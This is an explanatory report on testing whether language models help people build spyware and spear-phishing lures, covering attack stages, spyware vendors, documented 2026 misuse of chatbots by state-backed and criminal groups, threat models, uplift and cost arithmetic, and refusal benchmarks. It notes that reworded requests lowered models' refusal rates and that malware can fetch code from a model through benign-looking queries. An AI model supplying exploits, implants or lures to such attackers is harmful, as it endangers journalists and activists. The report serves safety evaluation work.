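# Testing Whether Language Models Can Help Write Spyware and Spear-Phishing Lures

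## Spyware, lures and the terms used in testing

Spyware is software that someone installs on a device without the owner's informed consent to collect messages, location, files or sound. It often arrives through a lure, a message meant to make its reader open a link or file, or give up a password. Sending such messages is called phishing, or spear phishing when the sender tailors the lure to one person. Large language models can produce both the code that makes up most of the work of building spyware and the prose needed for a lure, and some attackers already use them for parts of this work. Model developers, government institutes and academic researchers therefore test how much a given model would help someone who wanted to spy on a phone or computer.

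A language model can be useful at one stage of an attack and worthless at the next.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker begins by finding out about the target: which phone or computer the person uses, which version of the software it runs, and whom the person trusts. The next step is delivery, in which a link, a file or a web page under the attacker's control reaches the device. The attacker then has to get past the device's defences, which may require an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. One exploit is rarely enough on a current phone. The glossary in Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023), an investigation of the spyware vendor Intellexa, notes that exploits on modern mobile devices must bypass many layers of defence. Attackers therefore link several exploits into a chain. The first might take over the browser, and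 another might break out of the closed compartment in which the browser runs.

The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. After the maker publishes a fix, the exploit still works on any device whose owner has not installed the fix.

After exploitation, the attacker installs the implant, the part of spyware that stays on the device and sends data out. It can also switch on the microphone and camera. The implant has to stay hidden, and evasion is the general term for keeping security products from recognising malicious code or messages. A burst of unexplained traffic can reveal the implant when it sends data out. The spyware of the Israeli company Candiru often encrypts its traffic and sends stolen data in small portions, according to Digi24's *O companie israeliană specializată în tehnologia publicitară a contribuit la instalarea*.

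Real attacks skip stages. If a person types their email password into a fake login page, the attacker gets access to the mailbox without an exploit or an implant. The attacker's route determines how much of the work is code and how much is persuasion.

### A message tailored to one person

In April 2026 three organisations published findings on a campaign against journalists from Egypt and Lebanon. They were Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that runs a security helpline; SMEX, a similar group in Beirut; and Lookout, a mobile security company. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026) that the attackers went after their targets' Apple, Microsoft and Google accounts. The targets included the exiled Egyptian journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar, the Egyptian journalist and politician Ahmed Tantawy and an unnamed Lebanese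 journalist.

Al-A'sar told CyberScoop that the suspicious link came from someone he had been talking to about a job. He was wary because his phone had been a target before, when the Egyptian authorities arrested him in 2018, so he took the link to Access Now. A test in which a model writes one email with no prior contact measures only part of the skill needed to deliver a lure through a conversation like this.

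The campaign also used spyware. In October 2025 the security company ESET described two strains of Android spyware, which it named ProSpy and ToSpy, that posed as messaging apps and targeted users in the United Arab Emirates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian Cyber Espionage Group* reports that Lookout, which tracks both strains as ProSpy, found that the attackers had used them against civil society in the campaign that Access Now identified. Victims who mistake such an app for a messenger install it themselves, so the disguise can replace an exploit and costs far less. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now says in the group's *Espionage for repression* that spear phishing is often a cheaper alternative to spyware, or a complement to it.

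It is unclear who ordered the campaign. Lookout judged it "most likely" a hack-for-hire operation, in which a client pays outsiders to do the break-in, with ties to a suspected South Asian espionage group known as Bitter. Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs Access Now's helpline, conceded that researchers could not technically confirm a government's involvement. allAfrica's *Egyptian, Lebanese Journalists Targeted in Cyber Attacks* quotes him as saying that the choice of targets, the technology and the cost of such services strongly suggested it. This evidence is circumstantial and does not identify the client.

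### An attack that needs no click

A zero-click attack infects a device without any action by the target. On 15 October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, described one that works through online advertising. Its *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) presents this as the first technical demonstration of such infections outside a laboratory.

The method relies on the automatic auctions through which advertisers buy space. When a web page or app has a slot to fill, an auction picks the ad in a fraction of a second, and bidders receive details of the device, including an advertising identifier, an internet address and a location. Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, bought slots in these auctions. Many of its ads carried a small script that contacted a Discover-Tech server as soon as the ad loaded. Clubic's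 *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* reports that for most people the server sent nothing back, though the ad might still pick up cookies and the device's address. If a client had selected the device beforehand, the server returned code that allowed the device to be infected. The ad could load in the background without appearing on the screen.

Citizen Lab examined devices belonging to the media network Al Jazeera, which supplied network logs showing the stages in order. A device contacted Discover-Tech's servers, then a server that assessed the device, then a command server, which an operator uses to control an implant. Citizen Lab also recovered a file from a Windows computer and concluded with high confidence that it was a recent version of Candiru's spyware.

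The number of victims is less certain. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reported that devices belonging to at least 45 journalists were infected, while ConsumerAffairs' *Some internet ads aren’t just annoying — they’re dangerous* reports that attackers targeted at least 45 devices. The second wording is safer because infection has been established for only some of the devices. The spread of the ads does not indicate how many devices were infected either. Citizen Lab found Discover-Tech's ads on more than 120,000 websites and 70,000 apps over four months in 2026, but most devices that loaded one were never a client's target.

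No one writes a lure in this sequence, so even perfect spear-phishing messages from a model would have added nothing to the attack. A model that could find flaws in browsers and write exploits for them might have added a great deal.

Zero-click and zero-day are easy to confuse, but a case from Serbia illustrates the difference. Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation found signs that Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, had been active on a student activist's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026. The attack came through Apple's iMessage and needed no click. Citizen Lab believed that Apple had fixed the flaw as of iOS 18.4.1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. Apple released that version in April 2025, so if Citizen Lab is right, the flaw was no longer a zero-day by December, and the phone was probably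 running older software.

### Installation by someone who holds the device

An attacker who has the phone and can unlock it needs no lure and often no exploit. In 2024 Russia's Federal Security Service detained a programmer whom the authorities accused of donating money to Ukraine, and secretly installed spyware on his Android phone. The spyware could track the phone's location, among other things. The Hacker News reported the case that December, citing an investigation by the group First Department and Citizen Lab. A partner or relative who knows the passcode can install much simpler spyware the same way.

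Someone holding the device can also search it with forensic tools. Russian authorities used tools made by Cellebrite to get into the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov, according to Citizen Lab's *Publications*. This kind of extraction copies what is on the phone at that moment. An implant keeps collecting after the owner has the phone back, so its maker has to find ways to hide it and send data out. Those are the parts of this route where a model that writes code could help.

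### Who builds spyware and who buys it

Much of the most capable spyware comes from commercial surveillance vendors, which build hacking tools and sell them, mainly to governments. SMEX (2025) drew on news reports, court documents, leaks and company records, and identified NSO Group, the Cytrox/Intellexa group, Cellebrite and Candiru (also called Saito Tech) as the most active vendors in West Asia and North Africa. This method can count only activity that someone has exposed.

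The spyware company Candiru grew from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 in 2018, and its revenue rose from a reported $10 million in 2016 to between $20 million and $30 million in 2018, according to Recorded Future (2025), which drew on filings from a former senior employee's lawsuit. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) reported that the company charged an extra €1.5 million for the ability to run any command on a target's computer. Citizen Lab found this especially worrying because a customer could use it to plant incriminating files. The tool that infected Al Jazeera's devices cost "several million dollars", according to TechRadar's *Just when we thought targeted ads couldn't get any worse*, and no one has established which government or governments used it. The US Commerce Department put Candiru on its trade blacklist in 2021 and appears to have removed it in July 2026.

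Much of that money goes on exploits. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a reliable exploit for Google's Chrome browser, including the escape from the browser's sandbox, at $100,000 to $300,000. The broker Zerodium offered millions in 2019 for a full zero-click chain against a phone. Once someone discovers the flaw and the maker fixes it, buyers need another exploit. Google has linked 15 zero-days to Intellexa alone.

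Vendors also develop ways to get spyware onto a device. Intellexa's products included several systems that open a malicious link on a target's device without a click from the target, which The Hacker News (2025) lists as Triton, Thor and Oberon. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) judges with high confidence that leaked files about the company's internal operations are genuine.

Prices like these keep the numbers of buyers and targets small. Google's *Buying Spying* notes that spyware reaches few users compared with other cyber threats, but that those users include journalists, human rights defenders, dissidents and opposition politicians. Hack-for-hire groups, such as the one behind the Egyptian and Lebanese campaign, serve clients who want something cheaper or harder to trace. The worry is that language models could let people who can't afford spyware or hired hackers do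 the work themselves.

### Refusal, ability, uplift and cost

A test of a model can measure four different things, and a headline such as "the model can write malware" usually doesn't make clear which one the tester meant.

A model refuses when it declines to help with a harmful request. Testers send it a set of such requests and report the refusal rate, the share it declines. The rate describes the model together with its safeguards, meaning its refusal training and any filters, monitoring and access limits the developer has added.

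Ability is what the model can do when nothing holds it back. To measure it, the tester sets tasks whose results a machine can check, such as writing an exploit that works against a deliberately flawed program on an isolated computer, and counts the successes. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. A low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the tester put too little effort into elicitation.

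Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other tools available, such as a search engine and published code. At its simplest, it is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Measuring uplift properly requires a trial with human participants, some of whom work without the model.

Cost is the money, time and skill an attacker spends to get one usable result, including what is spent on failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. This is usually quick for an exploit, which either works or does not, but the attacker may have to send a lure to find out whether it works.

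Suppose a hypothetical model declines 190 of 200 requests for help with spyware, a refusal rate of 95%. With its safeguards removed, it writes a working exploit in 30 of 50 test tasks, an ability score of 60%. The refusal rate alone would make the model look safe, but anyone who got past the safeguards could use it to write exploits. If it is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, users can train it to stop refusing. A weak model, by contrast, may agree to every request but produce code that doesn't run.

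A model's uplift depends on who uses it. Suppose specialists solve 28 of the 50 tasks with their usual tools and 30 with the model, an uplift of 4 percentage points. Beginners using the same model might go from 2 tasks to 15, an uplift of 26 points.

At $20 an attempt and a 60% success rate, each working exploit costs this model's user about $33. On harder tasks, where one attempt in fifty succeeds, each costs $1,000. Even that is a small fraction of the price of a Chrome exploit, but the comparison is too favorable to the model. The buyer of a Chrome exploit gets an unpatched flaw and code that works reliably on many devices, while a program that testers deliberately made vulnerable may be far easier to break than a current browser.

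## Choosing the attacker and the step to test

A language model that turns beginners into passable attackers may barely help specialists, so an evaluator has to decide which kind of attacker to consider before choosing a task. The evaluator records that decision in a threat model, which describes the attacker's skills, budget, target and goal.

### Writing a threat model

The evaluator first states the attacker's goal specifically enough that someone could check whether it was met. "Spying on a phone" is too vague. "Reading one named person's messages for a month without that person noticing" specifies the number of targets, the data the attacker wants and how long the implant must stay hidden. The evaluator then lists the attacker's means, such as programming skill, money, time and physical access to the device. The list should also include the models the attacker can use, because an ordinary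 chat account is subject to the developer's safeguards, while an open-weight model run on a rented machine may have none.

Next the evaluator lists every step of the attack and notes what this attacker would do at each one without a model: buy a tool, copy published code, pay someone, or give up. These alternatives are the baseline for measuring uplift. For example, a model that can write a simple tracking app offers little to a person who would otherwise have bought one.

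Suppose a model writes excellent lures in any language but can't produce an exploit for an up-to-date phone. An evaluator considering an attacker who wants email passwords will call the model dangerous, while an evaluator considering an attacker who wants a hidden implant on a current iPhone will call the risk low from the same scores. Both can be right, so nobody can check a claim that a model "poses low risk" unless the evaluator specifies the attacker.

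Evaluators can also easily pick an attacker for whom the model could make little difference. A complete novice, for instance, may fail at a simple step, such as setting up a server, that a slightly more skilled person would complete in an afternoon. An evaluator who tests only novices and specialists will miss the people in between, who may gain the most.

### Four attackers

The table compares four attackers who might want spyware on someone's device. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and a real threat model would be narrower.

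| Attacker | Already has | Often lacks | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive partner | The device, often the passcode, close knowledge of the target | Any programming skill | Whether a novice can get a working implant that stays hidden |
| Low-skill group | Time, some scripting ability, many possible targets | Fluent language, custom code, discipline | Lures and fake websites, simple implants, evasion |
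| Hack-for-hire firm | Practised operators, paying clients | Staff hours, expensive exploits | Research on targets and long conversations with them |
| Commercial vendor | Exploit developers, millions in revenue | New zero-days when old ones stop working | Finding flaws in current phones and building reliable exploit chains |

The main question for the abusive partner is whether the model gives usable help to someone who can't describe the problem in technical terms and can't repair code that fails. Scores on lure writing or browser exploits are almost no use for judging this case, because the partner can get at the device directly. Speed and scale don't matter because there is only one target.

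A spyware vendor like Candiru already has people who can write an implant, but it keeps needing new exploits. It can also afford to run an open-weight model on its own machines, so a public chatbot's refusal rate matters little in its case.

### What attackers have asked models for

Testers can check guesses like these against how attackers actually use models. Google's threat analysts regularly report how they have seen state-backed and criminal hackers use Google's Gemini models and other AI tools. The February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers the last quarter of 2025.

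Much of the reported misuse of Gemini concerned people rather than software. The Iranian government-backed group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to work out a persona or scenario that would draw the target into conversation. The group also used Gemini to find official email addresses and to translate. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. A group called UNC6418 used it to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

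APT42 and UNC2970 are government-backed, yet they still wanted help with research and language. A hack-for-hire firm does much the same work for its clients, so it would probably want the same help. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for cases where a model keeps up a believable conversation over many messages before the target receives anything malicious. Mostafa Al-A'sar was sent a link after a discussion about a job, which fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that a model wrote any of the messages. An evaluator concerned with hack-for-hire firms should test a whole conversation and count the operator hours the model saves.

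The same groups also wanted help with code, usually for routine tasks. APT42 used Gemini to debug code and generate parts of its tools. UNC795, a group based in China, used it several days a week to troubleshoot code and do research. Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to build things that broke Google's policies. As of February, Google's analysts had not seen any state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

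HONESTCUE, a piece of malware from that period, sends a request to Gemini while it runs and receives source code for its next stage, probably to hinder security products. Google's analysts suspected that a single developer or small group with modest skills wrote it. They also noted that the request would probably not look malicious out of context. Evaluators who test only openly harmful requests would miss this kind of use.

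### A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI

The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a more serious case. Criminals planning to break into many systems at once had a zero-day exploit that the analysts believed someone had developed with AI. It was the first time the analysts had caught an attacker with such an exploit. It got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page.

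That belief rested mainly on the script's style. The script had explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial, detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Security researchers use such scores to rate published flaws, and a criminal has little reason to put one in a private tool. The analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. They did not believe the model was Gemini.

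The kind of flaw also makes a language model's involvement more plausible. People find such flaws too, so this isn't proof. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login logic, which contradicted the rule that users must pass a second check. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss contradictions like this. A language model can read the code and compare what the developer meant with what the program does.

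The exploit may never have worked in a real attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. The exploit also needed a valid username and password, so the criminals would first have had to steal or buy them. A model could also help with phishing for these credentials, and an evaluator who scored only the exploit would miss that step.

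Later in 2026, attackers gave AI more of the work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a suspected profit-seeking attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials. A China-linked espionage group used Claude, Gemini or Codex to write exploit scripts and spear-phishing lures, two abilities that evaluators usually test separately, and to fix errors. As of September, Google's analysts had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

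By November they were describing systems that came closer to it. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, AI agents can now compare a program before and after a security update, work out what the update fixed, then write an exploit and test it. Researchers linked one such system, which worked without human involvement, to activity against French websites. John Hultquist, the threat group's chief analyst, said attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. For spyware, this mainly raises the danger to people who install updates late. It is less useful to a vendor that needs an exploit for a fully updated phone.

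### GreyVibe, a low-skill group with Android spyware

On 28 May 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure (2026) published its findings on a group it calls GreyVibe, which has targeted soldiers, government bodies and businesses in Ukraine since at least August 2025. The full report, *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026), rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate. The group's members speak Russian and share the Russian state's aims, but their exact relationship to the state is unclear.

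GreyVibe used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram throughout its operations. It used AI tools to make pictures and web pages for its lures. It probably also used them to help write LegionRelay, an implant for Windows computers, and several obfuscators, which scramble code so that security products don't recognise it. WithSecure has moderate-to-high confidence that the group built its four obfuscators itself, but only moderate confidence that a model helped with several of them.

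The group also used FallSpy, Android spyware that collects contacts, call logs, media files and the phone's last known location. It spread FallSpy partly through fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs, which offered the spyware as an app to download. Operators posing as women on Telegram built trust with some victims before sending them to these sites. The confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv.

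WithSecure does not list FallSpy among the tools that GreyVibe built with AI, so saying that the group used a chatbot to write this Android spyware would go beyond the evidence. In the phone attacks, the documented help from AI went into the images and websites that persuaded people to install the app. An evaluator who tested only whether a model could write an Android implant would have missed that help.

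A test that checks only whether code runs would also miss design flaws like those in LegionRelay. Operators used the implant to take files, screenshots, browser data, and Telegram and WhatsApp data from victims' computers. But its flaws exposed part of its control system, and the security company WithSecure used them to watch the group's activity over an extended period. It is unknown whether the flaws came from the model or from the people directing it.

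Hassan Nejad gives three likely reasons for the group's reliance on AI: it filled gaps in skill, it saved time, and the new code carried few traces of earlier operations. Test designers can easily overlook the third reason. Investigators often connect attacks by finding reused code, so a group that can easily rewrite its tools is harder to track across campaigns, even if the new tools are no better.

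### How far misuse reports can be trusted

An AI company mainly sees misuse of its own services. Google can examine the requests that APT42 sent to Gemini, but the criminals' zero-day probably came from another company's model or an open-weight one, so Google's analysts had only the finished script to examine. A security company such as WithSecure works from the files and servers that attackers leave behind. Both may miss someone who runs an open-weight model privately and removes these traces.

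Careless attackers are therefore likely to be overrepresented, and the most capable users of AI may be quite different from them. GreyVibe, for example, uploaded hundreds of development samples to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, and one of its developers left a username in a file.

Style is also uncertain evidence of authorship. The clearest sign in GreyVibe's code was a comment, very probably written by a model, that the user had explicitly requested a particular technique. Most of the other signs were long explanatory comments and debugging messages. Anyone can delete those, and a programmer who learned from tutorials may write similar ones. In a statement quoted by Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Hultquist said there were probably many more zero-days made with AI than Google could trace. This is plausible, but it is a guess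 about cases nobody has identified.

The reports may also describe some of the same people. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the CANFAIL malware family, which it linked to suspected Russian attackers, contained model-written filler code to disguise what the program did. Hassan Nejad found that the CANFAIL phishing Google had described earlier overlapped significantly with GreyVibe's activity. Counting the CANFAIL attackers and GreyVibe as two groups that use AI for evasion may therefore count one group twice.

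Even a well-documented case shows only that an attacker used a chatbot, not that it needed one. Without a chatbot, GreyVibe might have bought an obfuscator or found another developer. These reports are also little help in assessing the abusive partner. Analysts who track espionage and organised crime are not looking for one person asking about one phone, so the absence of such cases from their reports doesn't show that they are rare.

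### Finding the costly step

After choosing the attacker, the evaluator has to choose which step of the attack to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed choosing by cost. They argued that AI does the most damage where it makes an expensive part of an attack cheap.

Their method has four stages. First, evaluators assemble a set of typical attacks. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Second, evaluators look for the bottlenecks in each attack. Third, they write tests for those steps. Finally, they run a model on the tests and estimate how much easier it would make the attack, measured for instance by time taken or success rate.

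To find the bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen well-known attacks, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts had to assume a colleague of median skill was doing the work without AI tools. They estimated the days of labour and other expenses for each phase, and the team converted the labour into dollars. Any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost counted as a bottleneck.

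| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (for example, stealing the data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the implant) | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

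Each share is the most a model could save by helping with that step alone. If a model made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 36% less, and the same budget would pay for roughly 1.6 times as many attacks (1/(1 − 0.36)). Free installation would save only 3%. One unusual case can shift these averages, though. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11%.

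The calculation assumes a professional attacker who can complete every phase and only has to pay for the time. A percentage saving in cost doesn't measure how much a model helps a beginner who can't write an exploit at all, because the model lets them do something they couldn't do before. All thirteen attacks hit organisations or infrastructure, and none was an operation to put spyware on one person's phone. To study spyware, an evaluator would have to repeat the calculation with cases like the Egyptian and Lebanese campaign, where studying the target and talking to him might take a much larger share of the time.

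Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and did better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are of historical interest. The team also found that evaluators paid a lot of attention to exploits and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a system. That criticism is still relevant because all three neglected steps appear in the misuse cases of 2026.

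Google's later misuse reports add to the evidence behind this framework. The May 2026 edition sorts attackers' uses of AI by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the framework also uses, so an evaluator can compare the new cases with the old basket. Two additions look necessary. First, the basket should include exploits that AI agents build from security updates, because these shorten the time an owner has to install a fix. Second, the six-hour credential theft is a reason to add tests in which a single system has to complete several phases in a row, since testing each phase separately assumes that a person carries the work from one to the next.

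### How the steps multiply

Costs are one way to compare steps, and chances of success are another. The following figures are invented. An attacker sends a lure to 1,000 people, and 90% of them receive it. Of those, 4% click, a placeholder rather than a measured click rate. The exploit works on 5% of the clickers' devices, and 50% of the implants survive detection. The expected number of lasting infections is

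1,000 × 0.90 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9.

In other words, 900 people receive the message, 36 click, and the exploit works on 1.8 devices on average, of which half stay infected.

| Change to the invented campaign | Expected infections |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Clicks rise from 4% to 10% | 2.25 |
| The exploit's reach rises from 5% to 20% | 3.6 |
| Both | 9 |

Better lures alone add 1.35 infections and a better exploit alone adds 2.7, for a sum of 4.05. Making both improvements at once adds 8.1, twice that sum. An evaluator who measures the two abilities separately and adds the gains will underestimate a model that improves both.

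The multiplication also shows which steps have the most room for improvement. Perfect delivery would raise the total by only 11%, because 90% of the messages already arrive. Perfect evasion would double it. Clicks could in principle rise 25-fold and the exploit's reach 20-fold, though no real campaign would come near either limit. The reach has to be the share among people who click. If they also tend to postpone updates, a figure for all phones will be too low.

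The calculation changes for a single target, because that person's phone is either vulnerable to the exploit or not. If it isn't, no lure will help. If the attacker already knows it is, the same invented figures give a 1.8% chance of a lasting infection (0.90 × 0.04 × 0.50), and raising the chance of a click to 10% increases that to 4.5%. This is one reason attackers study a target's device before they write anything. In one case in the May report, an attacker tried to use a language model to identify the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer.

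A zero-click attack does not need the target to click, so the click rate drops out of the calculation. With the other invented figures unchanged, the expected number of infections is 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 22.5, and better lures would not increase it. Raising the exploit's reach to 20% gives 90. However, zero-click attacks are much harder to build, so the same 5% reach would be far more difficult to achieve. For an abusive partner holding an unlocked phone, delivery, click and exploit are all certain or unnecessary, so a model could improve only the 50% chance that the implant stays hidden.

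## Testing whether a model refuses

After choosing an attacker and a step of the attack, an evaluator can test whether the model refuses to help with that step. The test requires no isolated network or human participants, so developers can repeat it for every new model. Comparing refusal rates across models can mislead, because each rate depends on which requests the tester collected, how many times the tester sent each one, and who decided whether an answer was a refusal.

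### Collecting the requests

Since 2023, researchers have published many sets of requests for malicious code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen of them. The smallest, JailbreakBench, has 100 requests, of which only about ten concern malware or hacking, and the largest has 12,662. Some researchers wrote their requests by hand, while others had a language model generate them or worked backwards from malicious programs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

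The thirteen sets have no shared categories. Meta's CyberSecEval sorts requests by what the attacker is doing, such as stealing data or avoiding detection. MOCHA sorts them into 13 kinds of malware, and several sets have no formal categories. A model that refuses 80% of the requests in each of two sets may be refusing quite different kinds of request.

The mix of requests within a single set also affects the refusal rate. In 2024, RMCBench tested eleven models on 473 requests, and they refused 28.71% on average. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that described a new program in ordinary language, but only 11.52% of those that started from existing code, such as requests to complete or translate it. These figures imply that about 60% of the requests described a new program. If only 40% had, the same models would have refused about 23% overall. The models are at least two years old,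 so the 28.71% figure is now of historical interest.

### Separating code from explanation

Many test sets mix requests for a program that records keystrokes with requests to explain how such programs work. An abusive partner who can't program, for example, could run the finished software but would gain little from the explanation, because they would still have to write one themselves.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five judge models, which are language models that label or score text, to sort 3,133 requests from four existing sets into requests for runnable code and requests for an explanation. Each request got the label that most judges chose. The label depends on the output the user wants, so a request to "develop" a plan counts as a request for explanation. The judges labelled 1,618 requests as code. After checking length and quality,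 Young and Moody kept 1,554 of these, whose text they plan to share only with researchers who apply. They also kept 388 explanation requests for comparison.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of explanation requests and 40% of code requests. Its score depends on the set:

| Share of code requests | Refused explanations | Refused code | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 40% = 8% | 80% |
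| Four-fifths | 0.2 × 90% = 18% | 0.8 × 40% = 32% | 50% |

The model is the same in every row. The mix of requests can even reverse a ranking. A second model that refuses 70% of both kinds of request would look worse than the first on the set that is mostly explanations and better on the set that is mostly code. For spyware, the second model is safer because it writes the program 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the first.

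A gap of 50 points between the two kinds of request is plausible. In their review, Young and Moody cite their unpublished test of thirteen coding models, whose gaps ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the subject of the requests rather than their form. The explanation requests in Young and Moody's bank all come from AdvBench, which also covers weapons and fraud, and models may refuse those subjects more readily than hacking.

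### Asking more than once

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. An average refusal rate of 80% can therefore describe two different models. One always refuses the same 80% of requests, and repeating those requests doesn't help an attacker. The other refuses every request 80% of the time. If its answers are independent, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A tester who sends each request only once can't tell these models apart.

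Refusal rates can also depend on how a request is worded. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology requests, collected five answers to each of 36 requests under each of several wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time under every wording, while Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% with the original wording to 86.7% with one alternative. Refusal rates for biology are weak evidence about spyware, but a swing as large as Nova Pro's is a good reason to test several wordings in any field. Refusal can also be circumvented. In MalwareBench, another of the thirteen sets, reworking 320 malicious requests lowered the average refusal rate from 60.93% to 39.92%.

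Testing more requests gives more information than collecting repeated answers to the same ones. *RefusalBench* reports a refusal rate of 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the original wording, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.7% to 98.8%. That interval is calculated as if the 180 answers were independent, but they come from only 36 requests, and the five answers to each request tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

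### Scoring the answers

A model may refuse outright, decline but offer safe advice, or appear to comply but leave out everything useful. A tester has to decide in advance which of these count as refusals. Most testers then use a judge model, or software that looks for typical refusal phrases, to apply that rule to thousands of answers.

MalwareBench scores each answer twice, once for whether the model refused and once for quality on a four-level scale. It also compares judge models with human experts on 300 answers. According to Young and Moody, GPT-4o matched the experts about 80% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 67%. Agreement for GPT-4o rose to about 90% when the four levels were grouped into the lower two and the upper two.

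Even a 90% accurate judge distorts the measured refusal rate. Suppose it recognises 90% of refusals and wrongly marks 10% of helpful answers as refusals. A model that refuses 95% of requests will appear to refuse 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and one that refuses 5% will appear to refuse 14%. Testers can estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

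An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. JAWS-Bench, which tests coding agents, first checks whether an agent complied and then whether its code runs. With plain text requests, the agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% ran from start to finish.

### Agreement between scorers

When several scorers label the same material, researchers often report kappa, a measure of how much more they agree than chance would produce:

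kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges label each of two invented sets of 100 requests. Their disagreements split evenly in both sets, so each judge labels 50 requests as code in the balanced set and 95 in the lopsided one.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges choose code | 45 | 90 |
| Both choose explanation | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
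| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The judges agree equally often in both sets. But in the lopsided set, two judges who each labelled a random 95% of requests as code would agree just as often, so kappa is zero. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for chance agreement with more than two judges.

For the bank of 3,133 requests, Young and Moody report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect agreement. They calculated it on only 2,488 requests, because at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer for each of the other 645. If those requests were harder to label, the figure is too high. Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. For RMCBench, it was about zero even though all 473 requests ended up labelled as code.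 For MalwareBench, the paper reports a perfect 1.000, but kappa is undefined there because all five judges labelled every request as code, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

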